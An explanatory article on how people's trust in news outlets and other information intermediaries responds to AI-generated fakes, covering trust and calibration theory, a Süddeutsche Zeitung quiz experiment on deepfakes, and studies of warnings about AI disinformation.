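# How people's trust in news outlets, search engines, marketplaces and AI assistants responds to poor AI-generated content

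## What it means for trust to respond well or badly

People learn most of what they know about the world from others. They read newspapers, use search engines, read reviews on shopping sites, ask strangers on question-and-answer forums and, now very often, ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT. These are all information intermediaries, meaning people, organisations or systems that select, check, summarise or pass on information that their users cannot easily check themselves.

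Generative AI, software that produces text and images on request, has made it easy to fill news outlets, search results, marketplaces and AI assistants' answers with material that reads well but may be wrong. Researchers have asked whether people get better at telling good content from bad when this happens or when they suspect it, or whether they stop believing anything, go elsewhere or carry on as before. Answering this requires a standard for what counts as a good response, because a fall in trust in the news could mean that people have noticed a real decline in quality or that they have stopped believing things that are true.

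### Why users cannot check

A newspaper is the easiest intermediary to analyse. Szegőfi and Heintz, in *Institutions of epistemic vigilance*, divide its work into gathering, verifying, editing and distributing information. On their account, verifying and editing mean that a newspaper does more than pass information on. In their imaginary murder case, a witness talks to the police, a police spokesperson talks to a reporter, the reporter looks for more witnesses and for camera footage, an editor checks the draft for inconsistencies and weak evidence, and an editor-in-chief decides whether to publish. A reader then learns that a certain Mr V. is a suspect and resolves never to do business with him, without having seen any evidence or met anyone involved.

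This arrangement saves readers a lot of work because they can monitor only the outlet instead of judging every witness and spokesperson. Szegőfi and Heintz suggest that search engines arguably do some of the same filtering.

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argued that nobody can avoid this kind of dependence. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer, though he had never done the research. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of his beliefs but not for all of them, and for many he lacked the training to do the research or to judge other people's. A layperson can instead have good grounds for thinking that someone else has good grounds for a belief. Hardwig thought this enough to make the layperson's belief rational. Otherwise, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and the more a society knew, the less rational its members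 would be. Someone who insisted on checking everything would end up with cruder and less tested opinions than someone who deferred to experts. Asking a second expert about the first is sensible, he added, but the layperson then has to rely on the second expert.

The weak point is the phrase "good grounds for thinking". Hardwig conceded that a layperson can spot only the more obvious quacks. C. Thi Nguyen, another philosopher, calls a field a "cognitive island" if only experts can evaluate other experts and outsiders have no test of their own, even an indirect one. People can check plenty of everyday information themselves, as when they test a weather forecast by waiting a day. A parent deciding about a vaccine has no such option, and most of what people look up probably falls somewhere between the two.

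So users judge an intermediary largely by its name, its past record and how careful its writing looks. These signs worked reasonably well when careful-looking writing took effort. If a publisher starts running unverified machine-written text without saying so, its name and polish stay the same, and a reader who looks only at the outlet sees no change.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust here means the belief that a source will be accurate and honest. Researchers usually measure it with surveys. Reliance means using a source, for example by visiting it, paying for it or following its advice. Trustworthiness is how accurate and honest the source actually is.

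Philosophers generally mean something more by trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes it as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property, and reports that most philosophers count trust as reliance plus something else, though they disagree about what. One popular test is whether a failure can be a betrayal, as when a friend breaks a promise, and not just a disappointment, as when an alarm clock breaks. The thinner definition leaves open whether a search engine or an AI assistant can betray anybody, and most of the empirical work doesn't depend on the answer. Two other points from the philosophical literature do matter here. Trust is usually limited to particular subjects, so a person may trust a doctor about sore throats but not about investments. People can also rely on something without being sure of it, as when they plan around a train arriving while doubting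 that it will.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that trust is worth having only when the person or institution being trusted is trustworthy. In her 2002 BBC lecture *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, she challenged the familiar claim that society faces a crisis of trust and ought to rebuild it, partly because she disagreed with that goal. In a 2013 talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she said, "Intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim." Her lecture on auditing, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, gives an example of failure in each direction. Investors misplaced their trust when they handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and parents misplaced their mistrust when they refused their children the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they wrongly thought it riskier than the disease. A campaign to raise trust in general would have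 helped the parents but harmed the investors.

O'Neill's goal, applied to information, is calibration, the match between how much people trust a source and how often it is right.

O'Neill also complained about the evidence. Pollsters ask whether people trust journalists, and respondents have to combine their views of particular journalists on particular subjects into one answer. They also risk nothing by giving it. She contrasted these answers with what she called active trust, which people show by what they do. People who say they distrust the police still call them when trouble threatens, while people who really distrust tap water boil it or buy bottled water. She made an exception for people who have no alternative, because their behaviour is equally poor evidence of trust and distrust.

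That exception covers a good deal of online life. A reader who keeps paying for a newspaper when rival papers are a click away gives some evidence of trust, but a person whose search engine puts a machine-written summary above the links may read the summary simply because it is there. Stated distrust also seems to be more than noise, since surveys and behaviour measure different things and each misses something. Somebody can go on opening the same news site every morning but believe fewer of its stories, and a count of visits would not show that.

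### How people can react to a worse channel

Suppose one in twenty hotel descriptions on a travel site used to be wrong, and one in five is wrong now that the site has filled with machine-written listings. A regular user could react in several ways.

Recalibration is a change that brings trust closer to the source's accuracy. Here it means trusting the site somewhat less, ideally by learning which listings to doubt. Recalibration can also raise trust when a source is more accurate than people had assumed.

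Over-distrust is more distrust than the error rate warrants, and it leads the user to reject true information along with the false. Four in five of the listings are still right, so a user who now disbelieves all of them is wrong about most of them. The user may also start to distrust other travel sites without good reason, which researchers call spillover.

Abandonment means that people stop using the site because it has become unreliable. Researchers must distinguish this from leaving for something more convenient, which reduces traffic in the same way but isn't evidence of lost trust. Whether leaving is wise depends on where the user goes next. Leaving a site that is 80% accurate is an improvement if the user switches to a guidebook that is 95% accurate, but not if they rely on rumour instead.

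The user may also not change at all. This is often a failure, but the *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry distinguishes trust that is justified, because it fits the evidence a person has, from trust that is well-grounded, because its object is trustworthy. If a site gets worse without any outward sign, its users are mistaken about it but hardly foolish, because their trust was justified even though it is no longer well-grounded.

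The remaining possibility is that a user trusts the site less but uses it as much as before. O'Neill wrote in 2002 that people who cannot check their sources may "for practical purposes place trust in the very sources" they claim to distrust. Surveyed trust can therefore fall while use stays the same, because people can rely on something they doubt. This response is healthy if the user now phones the hotel before booking, but the doubt gives no protection if it doesn't change which listings the user acts on.

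### Telling recalibration from over-distrust

Recalibration and over-distrust can look the same, because in both cases people believe less than they used to. An invented example with round numbers shows how to tell them apart.

A channel carries 100 items, of which 80 are true. A trusting reader believes 90% of the true items and 40% of the false ones. The reader therefore believes 72 true items and rejects 12 false ones, making 84 correct judgements out of 100.

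Now the reader hears that the channel has a problem and becomes more careful. If the care is selective, the reader believes 88% of the 80 true items and only 20% of the 20 false ones, and so judges 86.4 of the 100 items correctly (70.4 true and 16 false). If the reader instead becomes more suspicious of everything, believing 70% of the true items and 20% of the false ones, the total is 72 (56 true and 16 false). Both responses halve the number of false items the reader believes, but selective care leaves the reader better informed than before, while general suspicion leaves the reader considerably worse informed.

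The result depends on how many true items the channel contains. In the table below, only that number changes, and each reader's habits stay the same.

| Reader | Believes of true items | Believes of false items | Correct if 80 are true | Correct if 50 are true | Correct if 95 are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 90% | 40% | 84 | 75 | 88.5 |
| Recalibrated | 88% | 20% | 86.4 | 84 | 87.6 |
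| Suspicious | 70% | 20% | 72 | 75 | 70.5 |

When half the items are false, general suspicion doesn't lower a reader's score. The suspicious reader and the trusting reader both score 75, because the suspicious reader rejects one more false item for every extra true item wrongly rejected. As the share of true items rises, the same suspicion lowers the score more. At 95 true items, even the recalibrated reader scores slightly worse than the trusting one, because with so few false items, the gain from catching more of them is smaller than the two-point loss on the true items.

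The recalibrated reader is better than the other two at discrimination, the ability to tell true items from false ones, measured here as the share of true items believed minus the share of false items believed. The difference is 68 percentage points for the recalibrated reader and 50 for both the trusting and the suspicious reader, so the suspicious reader's extra caution has not improved discrimination.

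Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, recommend this gap, which they call discernment, as the main measure of interventions against misinformation. They recommend it because many studies had shown participants only false items, where the recalibrated reader and the suspicious reader would get the same score and a researcher would report success for both. They also advise looking at belief in true and in false items separately, since the same gap can come from believing more of everything or less of everything.

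In *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, Gawronski, Nahon and Ng use tools from the psychology of perception to make the same separation, between a person's sensitivity to the truth and the threshold at which that person accepts a claim. The suspicious reader has raised the threshold and left sensitivity roughly where it was. The paper's index of sensitivity, d′, converts the two percentages into positions on a bell curve before subtracting one from the other, so that changes near 0% or 100% count for more than changes in the middle. It is about 1.53 for the trusting reader, 2.02 for the recalibrated reader and 1.37 for the suspicious reader, who is slightly less sensitive than the trusting reader on this measure.

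People tend to need less evidence to believe claims that suit their existing views. A person could therefore become suspicious only of unwelcome news, and a single average measure of trust would hide this.

Deception bias is a general tendency to judge items false, whether or not they are, and truth bias is the opposite tendency. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) use both terms alongside discrimination in *Echoes of Doubt*. Given equal numbers of true and false items, the suspicious reader would call 55 out of 100 false, which is a mild deception bias. The recalibrated reader would call 46 false, which is still a slight truth bias.

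Comparing how much people believe with how much is true doesn't show whether they believe the right items. When 80 of 100 items are true, the trusting reader believes exactly 80 and so appears perfectly calibrated, but this reader has rejected eight truths and accepted eight falsehoods, and these 16 errors cancel out in the total. When 50 are true, the recalibrated reader believes 54 and the suspicious reader 45. Both totals are close to 50, but one reader makes nine more correct judgements per 100 items than the other. Calibration towards a channel as a whole is a useful idea, but it has to be combined with discrimination among the items inside it.

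### How much a mistake costs

Counting correct judgements treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Guay and colleagues point out that this is a choice and ask researchers to state it openly. In the channel with 80 true items, the suspicious reader gives up 16 truths to catch four extra falsehoods. This is not worthwhile for celebrity news, but it might be for medicine doses, if believing a wrong dose is more than four times as harmful as ignoring a right one.

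The share of false items matters at least as much as the weights. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, modelled a news diet in which 5% of items come from unreliable sources and people accept 60% of reliable news and 30% of misinformation. They calculated an overall score by subtracting accepted misinformation from accepted reliable news. In their simulation, cutting the acceptance of misinformation from 30% to zero improved the score about as much as raising the acceptance of reliable news from 60% to 61%. (Calculating directly from these figures gives a rise of just over one and a half percentage points, but their argument still holds.) So when most items are reliable, a small rise in general suspicion can cancel out the benefit of rejecting all the misinformation.

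One objection is that a few falsehoods might be extraordinarily harmful. The three authors reply that a true item could counter each of them, so believing the truth would be just as beneficial. That seems right only when the true item reaches the person who needs it. A bigger limit on the argument is the 5% figure, which comes from studies of people's overall news consumption in rich countries, published by 2022. One part of a marketplace, or the search results for an obscure question, could contain a far larger share of falsehoods than the average news diet, and the model would then give no reason to trust it. Judging whether suspicion of a particular channel is excessive therefore requires an estimate of how much of its content is false.

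This affects how to interpret experiments. One that shows equal numbers of true and false headlines corresponds to the middle column of the table, where general suspicion does no overall harm. The same suspicion would do damage in a channel that is mostly accurate. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* raises a related concern, that some of the general scepticism seen in studies may come from their design, for instance from showing more false items than true ones. Participants who notice that most of what they see is fake have good reason to grow wary.

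A fall in surveyed trust can be appropriate or mistaken. If a source has got worse, people should trust it less, and it would be troubling if a survey found no change. If the source is as good as ever, the same fall means people have lost trust in a source that still deserves it. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the source's accuracy as well as people's trust, and preferably also testing whether people believe the accurate items and not the inaccurate ones.

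### What researchers change

Studies of trust and AI often appear to disagree when they have in fact changed different things. Three need keeping apart.

Some studies vary how many errors a channel actually carries. One survey experiment, *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, gave some participants a news feed of mostly true headlines and others a feed of mostly false ones. Because the researchers know the share of true headlines in each feed, they can say how much belief was appropriate.

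Other studies vary awareness that AI fakes exist. Tulin and colleagues showed some of their 897 Canadian participants short videos on how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make political disinformation, then asked them to judge news items. The videos gave no tips for spotting fakes. They also didn't change the news items, so within the experiment, any true item that participants rejected because of the warning was a loss. Outside the experiment this is less clear, because a channel may be getting worse, and then somewhat more caution would be reasonable even from a person who doesn't know which items to doubt.

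A third group of studies varies a label saying that AI wrote or helped write an article, while the article stays the same. The label describes how the text was made, so it bears on accuracy only if labelled articles are wrong more or less often than unlabelled ones, and readers seldom know which. It may also bear on honesty, the other half of the definition of trust. O'Neill regarded deception, not error, as the real enemy of trust: a stranger who gives wrong directions in good faith is irritating, but one who misleads on purpose damages the relationship. A publisher that labels its AI use is being open about it, while one caught hiding it has given readers a reason for distrust even if every article was correct.

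## A German newspaper's field experiment: lower trust, more reading

In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2026), the economists Campante, Durante and colleagues measured both trust and reliance in the same people. They showed readers of a German newspaper how hard it is to recognise an AI-generated picture, asked how much they trusted various news sources, and then followed their visits and subscriptions for months. On average, readers said they trusted the newspaper slightly less, but they read it slightly more.

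The newspaper was the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* (SZ) of Munich, Germany's largest daily outside the tabloids, with about 260,000 printed copies a day and 285,000 online subscribers in 2024. It broke the story of the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies. Its online team often runs experiments on its readers, and one of the study's four authors, Felix Hagemeister, is a data scientist there. Filipe Campante of Johns Hopkins University came up with the idea after reading about deepfakes, realistic fake pictures, video or audio made with AI, before the 2024 American election. He told the journalism site Nieman Lab, in an article that opens beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*, that trustworthiness should become more valuable if it became scarce. People who learned how badly they spot fakes might then be more willing to pay for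 news they trust.

### The two quizzes

Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, SZ invited people to take a quiz through a pop-up shown to 1% of visitors to its website and an email to its subscribers. 17,199 people took part, and a computer randomly assigned each person one of two quizzes.

In the AI quiz, 8,525 people saw three pairs of pictures. Each pair had one real photograph and one picture that AI had made by altering a real photograph. Readers had to say which one came from AI, and could answer left, right, both or none. The other 8,674 people took a current-affairs quiz. They saw the same real photographs next to the unaltered originals of the fakes, and had to say which countries the pictures came from. The two groups saw very similar pictures and spent a similar time on them (about four minutes), but only the AI quiz group saw fakes.

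Readers got 28% of the answers right in the AI quiz and 88% in the current-affairs quiz. Guessing among the four options would get 25% right, so readers did hardly better than chance on the AI quiz. About 36% got all three pairs wrong and 2% got all three right. The answer format made the quiz harder than a plain choice between left and right, because a reader who thought neither picture looked artificial could answer "none" and be wrong. But the quiz worked as the researchers intended, because readers rated its difficulty at 4.7 out of 6, against 1.5 for the current-affairs quiz.

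Campante (2025), in *AI Misinformation and Trust in News*, registered the design publicly before the experiment began. The main outcomes in the registration were beliefs about misinformation and trust in the media, preference for subscribing, and later browsing and subscriptions. Listing them in advance makes it less likely that the researchers tried many outcomes and kept the ones that worked. The registration also included comparisons between subscribers and non-subscribers, heavy and light users, and high and low scorers on the quiz, without predicting the direction of any difference.

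The researchers could link the quiz to reading and subscription records for about 6,000 participants. These people had consented to tracking, according to Price (2025) in *AI increases misinformation–and the value of trusted news*, an article for the publishers' association Digital Content Next. About half were 60 or older.

### What readers said

Right after the quiz, readers rated how problematic they found it that anyone can now easily make and spread realistic disinformation, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (extremely). The AI quiz raised the average by 0.22 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely answers vary). The average was already about 5.6, so it had little room to rise. The effect is large in SDs partly because most readers gave similar answers.

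Trust fell much less. Readers rated six sources on a scale that ends at 3: SZ itself, the public broadcasters ARD and ZDF (as one source), the tabloid *Bild*, and three social media platforms. The SD figures below are each fall divided by the standard deviation of the answers.

| Source | Average trust (maximum 3) | Fall in points | Fall in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SZ | 2.90 | 0.019 | 0.06 |
| ARD/ZDF | 2.79 | 0.023 | 0.05 |
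| *Bild* | 0.79 | 0.049 | 0.06 |
| Instagram | 0.74 | 0.047 | 0.07 |
| TikTok | 0.25 | 0.020 | 0.04 |
| X | 0.24 | 0.031 | 0.06 |
| Combined index | 1.36 | 0.037 | 0.09 |

The fall for SZ is tiny, equivalent to about one reader in fifty marking it down by a full point and nobody else changing their rating. With 17,000 people, the researchers can still be fairly confident that the fall is real.

In July 2026, Campante and colleagues summarised the effect on trust as 0.05 SD. The working paper of the same title by Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) gave 0.1 SD in its abstract. Both effects are small. In the table, trust in single sources fell by 0.04 to 0.07 SD and the combined index fell by 0.09 SD. Averaging several answers smooths out some of the differences between people, so the index varies less than its parts and the same fall is larger when measured in SDs. The newer figure may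 therefore describe a typical single source and the older one the index, in which case the result hasn't changed.

An average trust score of 2.9 out of 3 means that most readers gave SZ the highest mark. If the quiz made some of them trust SZ more, they could not report it, while readers whose trust fell could. This could explain some of the average decline.

Readers also said how much they would pay for a subscription. The average was about 21, presumably euros a month, and the AI quiz did not change it. The estimate is precise enough to make a rise of more than about 1.3% unlikely. Price reported a 3.5% increase among readers who struggled with the quiz, but readers as a whole showed no sign of the increase Campante had hoped to find, at least in what they said they would pay.

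### What readers did

To measure reading, the researchers compared each person's daily visits to SZ's pages with their visits over the previous three weeks. They subtracted the change in the group that took the current-affairs quiz. In the first three days, the AI quiz added 0.11 visits a day to an average of 4.7, a rise of about 2.5%. That comes to one extra visit for every three readers over the three days.

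The quiz probably increased reading for about a week, perhaps a little longer. Over successive five-day periods, the effect fell from 0.085 extra visits a day to 0.063, 0.051 and 0.033, and only the first figure is clearly different from zero. Price wrote that the increase lasted more than two weeks. The averages over longer periods seem to support this (1.8% over five days, 1.6% over ten and 1.5% over fourteen), but each one includes the strong first days.

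Campante and colleagues tested several other explanations. The result was the same when they left out visits to SZ's survey pages, which suggests people weren't just coming back to take more quizzes. Social media did not bring the extra visits. Readers didn't click on more articles about AI, and SZ didn't publish more of them. Struggling with a quiz doesn't seem to matter either, since people who found the current-affairs quiz hard behaved like those who found it easy.

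Subscriptions changed more slowly. After two months, the two groups' retention rates were too close to tell apart. Retention was 0.7 percentage points higher in the AI group after three months and 1.2 points higher after five (the paper's summary gives 1.1). By then, about 4.1% of the comparison group had cancelled, against about 2.9% of the AI group, so the quiz reduced cancellations by nearly a third.

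The one-third drop in cancellations is a difference of only about 37 people between groups of roughly 3,000 subscribers each. The estimate is therefore imprecise, and the data are compatible with a drop of anywhere from 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. Campante and colleagues estimate that the gain is worth €456,000 a year to SZ. That figure must extend the result to subscribers who never took a quiz, so it depends on how many subscribers one counts. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, recently put SZ's digital subscriptions at only 105,000, apparently using a narrower definition than the paper does.

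It is also unclear how a four-minute quiz could affect cancellations months later, when its effect on visits had faded within weeks. Perhaps some people on the verge of cancelling enjoyed the paper for a week and then kept subscribing out of habit. The experiment can't confirm this, because nobody asked subscribers why they stayed.

In February 2026, a year after the quiz, the researchers surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found no remaining effect on concern or on trust in any source. The finding on concern is well supported, because the survey would almost certainly have detected an effect of the original size, 0.3 SD. But it could easily have missed a lasting fall in trust of 0.05 SD, since the margin of error was more than twice that. Trust in SZ averaged 2.997 out of 3, so almost everyone gave the top mark, and people who still answer a newspaper's surveys are unlikely to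 be disappointed with it.

### Why doubt might help a good newspaper

Campante and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which readers want accurate information and every outlet supplies it with some noise. Noise is the variance of an outlet's reports, or how widely they scatter around the truth. The noisier an outlet is, the less readers want it.

Generative AI adds an amount Δ of noise. An ordinary outlet lets all of it through, so its noise rises from σ to σ + Δ. A good outlet checks pictures and sources before it publishes and lets through only a fraction α (between 0 and 1) of the new noise, so its noise rises to σ + αΔ.

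Suppose the good outlet starts with a noise of 1 and the other with 2. AI then adds 2 units of noise, and the good outlet keeps out three quarters of it (α = 0.25). The good outlet's noise rises from 1 to 1.5 and the other's from 2 to 4. A reader is right to trust the good outlet less, because it is 50% noisier. But the gap between the two has grown from 1 to 2.5, so the reader has more reason to choose the good one.

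This explains how readers can trust an outlet less and rely on it more without being confused. Trust depends on how accurate the outlet is, while reliance also depends on what else is available. Similarly, a hiker whose map has become somewhat outdated may consult it more often after learning that half the signposts point the wrong way.

How well the good outlet has to filter depends on how demand responds to noise. Statisticians combining two noisy measurements usually weight each by one divided by its variance, and a reader might divide attention between outlets in the same way. This rule is only an illustration, but it makes the conditions easy to see.

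| Situation | Good outlet's noise | Other outlet's noise | Good outlet's share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Good outlet keeps out three quarters | 1.5 | 4 | 73% |
| Good outlet keeps out half | 2 | 4 | 67% |
| Good outlet keeps out nothing | 3 | 4 | 57% |

If the good outlet can't filter at all, it loses attention, because both outlets get the same extra noise and its original advantage matters less. The paper's model also implies that demand for quality outlets falls when AI affects all of them equally.

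The good outlet also has to filter out enough of the new noise. Under this rule, it gains only if (σ₂ + Δ)/(σ₁ + αΔ) is larger than σ₂/σ₁, which simplifies to α < σ₁/σ₂, where σ₁ is its own starting noise and σ₂ the other outlet's. In the example, it must keep out more than half of the new noise, however large the shock is. If the other outlet had started with a noise of 10 instead of 2, the good outlet would have to keep out more than nine tenths. An outlet with a larger lead in accuracy has to filter more because the same amount of new noise is a larger proportional increase for it than for an unreliable outlet. The authors likewise say that demand grows only for outlets that are trustworthy enough.

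Readers can also give up on news altogether. In the example, both outlets have become less informative, which gives people a reason to read less. The good outlet's share rises from 67% to 73%, but if total reading falls by more than about 8%, it ends up with less attention than before.

The model also requires readers to know which outlet does the checking. If every outlet claims to verify its pictures and readers can't tell which ones do, they may assume all of them let through the same amount of noise. An outlet that does check its pictures then pays for the work and gains nothing.

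In an extension of the model, outlets choose how much to filter, and each further reduction in noise costs more than the last. Rising misinformation then generally leads good outlets to invest more in checking. In another extension, outlets also set prices, and trustworthy ones can charge more and still sell more. The experiment gives little support to this prediction about prices, since readers' stated willingness to pay stayed about the same. In some markets, poor content also drives good suppliers out before they can benefit from being scarce.

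### How far the result reaches

The result fits the model but tests only part of it. The model predicts that readers will move from worse sources to better ones, but the researchers could see only what people did on SZ's pages. The extra visits might have replaced time on Instagram or with another good newspaper, or they might have been additional reading. The trust ratings are also inconclusive. Trust in *Bild* and Instagram fell by more points than trust in SZ, as the model would suggest, but trust in TikTok fell by about as much as trust in SZ, and TikTok's score of 0.25 left little room for a decline.

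The readers were also unusual, because 94% of those who took a quiz already paid for SZ, and their trust in it was close to the maximum. By comparison, 46% of German internet users say they generally trust the news, according to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *News Consumption through Social Media Is Increasing* (2026), although that survey asked a different question. SZ's subscribers already had a source they trusted, so they could turn to it when the quiz worried them. Someone without such a source might respond to the same worry by reading less of everything. The 1,004 participants who weren't subscribers are too few to test this, because an effect of 0.05 SD would be too small to detect in a group of that size.

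Roughly three quarters of the additional reading came from people who already read SZ a lot, and the rest from moderate readers. Heavy readers, who averaged 11.5 visits a day, added about a quarter of a visit. Light readers, who visited about once every three days, added practically nothing. They may still have responded, since even the same percentage increase as among heavy readers would have added less than 0.01 visits a day, far too little for the study to detect. But the data rule out light readers coming to SZ in large numbers.

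Other differences between groups are less certain. Readers who found their quiz hard increased their visits by 2.6% over five days, against 0.5% for those who didn't (Price, writing about the 2025 paper, gave 4% for the readers who struggled most). The gap between the two groups could be due to chance. The paper also notes that difficulty wasn't assigned at random, so people who find such quizzes hard may differ in other ways. The result is therefore weak evidence that people turn to a trusted source when they discover they can't detect fakes themselves. The same uncertainty applies to the finding that readers with little interest in politics responded more than readers with a lot. The less political readers read about 8% more politics and economics, while their sport reading stayed flat. For the whole sample, political and economic reading rose by about 3%, which could be due to chance.

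SZ gave the quiz itself, which may explain part of the result. Readers who had just failed to spot three fakes may have come to see the world as untrustworthy and SZ as a safe source, or they may simply have appreciated a newspaper that took the problem seriously. The current-affairs quiz controls for enjoying a quiz from SZ, but not for the impression that SZ knows about AI fakes. A university could separate the two explanations by running the same quiz without SZ's name on it.

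The experiment changed readers' awareness of AI fakes but not SZ's own reporting, so it shows how readers treat a good source when they start to worry about other sources. They might react very differently if they learned that SZ itself had published fakes. In the model, they would conclude that α was higher than they had thought, and the newspaper's advantage would shrink or vanish. The study is not evidence that a publisher can fill its pages with unchecked AI text and keep its readers.

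It is hard to say whether the slight fall in trust was an error. SZ was as accurate after the quiz as before, so a reader whose trust already matched its accuracy had no reason to lower it. But a reader who gave SZ the top trust rating may have been too trusting, and the researchers didn't measure how often SZ is right. They also didn't test whether readers became better at telling true stories from false ones. Tulin and colleagues did test this after showing people videos about AI disinformation, and found that people became more disbelieving but no better at telling true from false. The increase in reading is easier to defend. If SZ is more accurate than most of what its readers see elsewhere, reading it more is a sensible response to fakes, even for someone who has become a little more doubtful about all news.

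Larger surveys offer some support for the idea that people turn to sources they trust when in doubt. When the Reuters Institute asked people where they would check information that might be false, 38% said a news source they trusted, 14% social media and 9% an AI chatbot (Press Gazette, 2025). Campante and colleagues use the same survey question to motivate their study. But respondents were only saying what they would do. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings* (2025) also notes that people of all ages still value trusted brands but use them less often than they once did. A newspaper could therefore lose readers every year even if most people say they would check a rumour there.

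### The second trial

In autumn 2025, the same team ran a much larger trial with SZ, which they registered as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025). They first planned for about 100,000 subscribers and later raised the number to about 150,000, in three groups of 50,000. One group received an article that teaches readers to recognise deepfake videos, with a quiz and advice on what to look for in each clip. A second group received an email with a different SZ story. The third received no email, so the researchers can measure the effect of an email from the newspaper by itself.

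The first trial mostly showed readers that they couldn't spot fakes. The second also tried to make them better at spotting them. Readers might then value the newspaper for teaching them something useful, or they might feel able to manage without its help. The second trial measures browsing and subscriptions but doesn't survey trust, so it can't show whether trust again falls while reading rises.

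The team has marked the trial as completed in the registry but has posted no results there, and their July 2026 presentation leaves it out. Even with 150,000 people, the results may be unclear because many subscribers ignore emails. If one in ten opened the article and its effect on them matched that of the first quiz, retention across the whole group would rise by only 0.12 percentage points, about as much as two groups of 50,000 would typically differ by chance.

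## Warnings about AI fakes: better judgement or general suspicion?

The SZ experiment did not show whether its readers' extra caution was better judgement or general suspicion. Other researchers have tried to distinguish the two by showing people fakes, or telling them about fakes, and then asking them to judge both true and false news.

In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin and colleagues tested a warning about AI fakes in November 2023, about a year after ChatGPT came out. They randomly assigned 897 participants, who closely resembled the Canadian adult population in age, gender and education, to three groups. One group watched a two-minute video about political disinformation, in which ChatGPT and Midjourney produced a fake article about Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes, with a realistic picture. A second group watched a video about art, in which the same tools produced a poem about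 a car made of potatoes, with a matching picture. The third group watched nothing. The study included the art video because seeing what the software can do might make people suspicious even without any mention of harm.

Most people who saw the disinformation video wrote that it scared them and that they did not know "what to believe anymore". All participants then read eight news items, each a headline with a picture, and judged whether the event described had happened. Four items reported real events, and the other four were AI-generated and described events that never happened. Because participants were judging the event, a true story with an AI-generated picture would still have counted as true.

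### More doubt, but no better judgement

People who had watched the disinformation video were more likely to call an item fake than people who had watched nothing. Their odds of doing so were 1.16 times as high, a difference of about four percentage points, or one extra "fake" verdict for every three or four people. The researchers found no sign that the extra verdicts fell mainly on the fakes, and belief in genuine news fell about as much as belief in invented news.

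People who saw the disinformation video were hardly better at telling true from false than those who saw no video. The sensitivity index d′, which is zero for someone who can't tell the two apart at all, averaged 0.14 with the video and 0.12 without it, both very low. Across the whole sample, people called the AI-made items fake only about five percentage points more often than the genuine ones, whereas even the suspicious reader in the earlier 100-item example had a gap of 50 points.

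The choice of items probably explains some of this. The researchers had tried out 19 items on 53 other people and avoided those that nearly everyone judged the same way. The remaining fakes were hard to recognise, and the warning gave no advice on recognising them, so participants' judgement was unlikely to improve much. Each person also judged only four items of each kind, so the group averages are compatible with a true difference in d′ of about 0.2 in either direction, and the study could have missed a modest improvement.

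The evidence for extra suspicion is also less solid than it first looks. The result of 1.16 comes from an analysis that treats some 7,200 ratings as independent, although each person gave eight of them and a doubtful person is likely to give several doubtful ratings. When the researchers instead calculated one bias score per person, the average moved in the expected direction, from −0.07 without a video to −0.22 with the disinformation video (negative scores mean a lean towards "fake"). But differences this large between the three groups would occur by chance about one time in nine.

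The art video's viewers fell between the other two groups, with 1.11 times the odds of answering "fake", which was not clearly different from either. So it remains unclear whether the talk of disinformation made people suspicious or whether the art video had nearly the same effect.

Tulin and colleagues also report a small deception bias in the sample as a whole. Participants judged 54% of the items fake when 50% were, which is far from general disbelief. The researchers suggest that even people who saw no video had this bias, perhaps because of years of media warnings, but the data don't establish this because the margin of error for that group includes no bias at all.

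### What earlier experiments had found

The worry is older than ChatGPT. In an experiment published in 2020, researchers at Loughborough University showed 2,005 British people a deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump crudely. Some saw only a short clip, while others saw the full version, which reveals that the comedian Jordan Peele is doing the voice. Whichever version people saw, about 15% to 17% said Obama had used the insult at some point. The short clips had a clearer effect on uncertainty. Among people who saw one of them, 35% to 37% said they didn't know whether he had, compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full version.

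People who were unsure also reported less trust in news on social media, and the Loughborough researchers concluded that deepfakes could erode trust by spreading uncertainty. But the estimated loss of trust through uncertainty was only 0.015 points on a four-point scale, and overall trust was practically the same whichever version people had watched. Every participant saw a deepfake, so the study also can't show what watching one does compared with watching nothing.

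In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) studied remedies for misinformation. In autumn 2022 they showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, tips on spotting misinformation or news coverage of it. A comparison group saw none of these. Participants then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two false ones.

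In the United States, five of the six kinds of post lowered belief in the false statements, but four of the six also lowered belief in the true ones. The researchers had designed half of the posts to avoid this side effect, for instance by adding that misinformation is not widespread, but these did no better. In Poland, only the fact-checks reduced false beliefs, while most of the posts made people more doubtful of true statements. In Hong Kong, none of the posts had a clear effect, possibly because the sample was younger.

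American participants who saw fact-checks became better at telling true from false, because their belief in the false statements fell much more than their belief in the true ones. The tips and the news coverage brought no clear improvement anywhere, and one version of the coverage made people in Poland worse at telling true from false. Fact-checks may have worked better because they give people information about a particular claim, while general coverage of misinformation mostly makes them worry.

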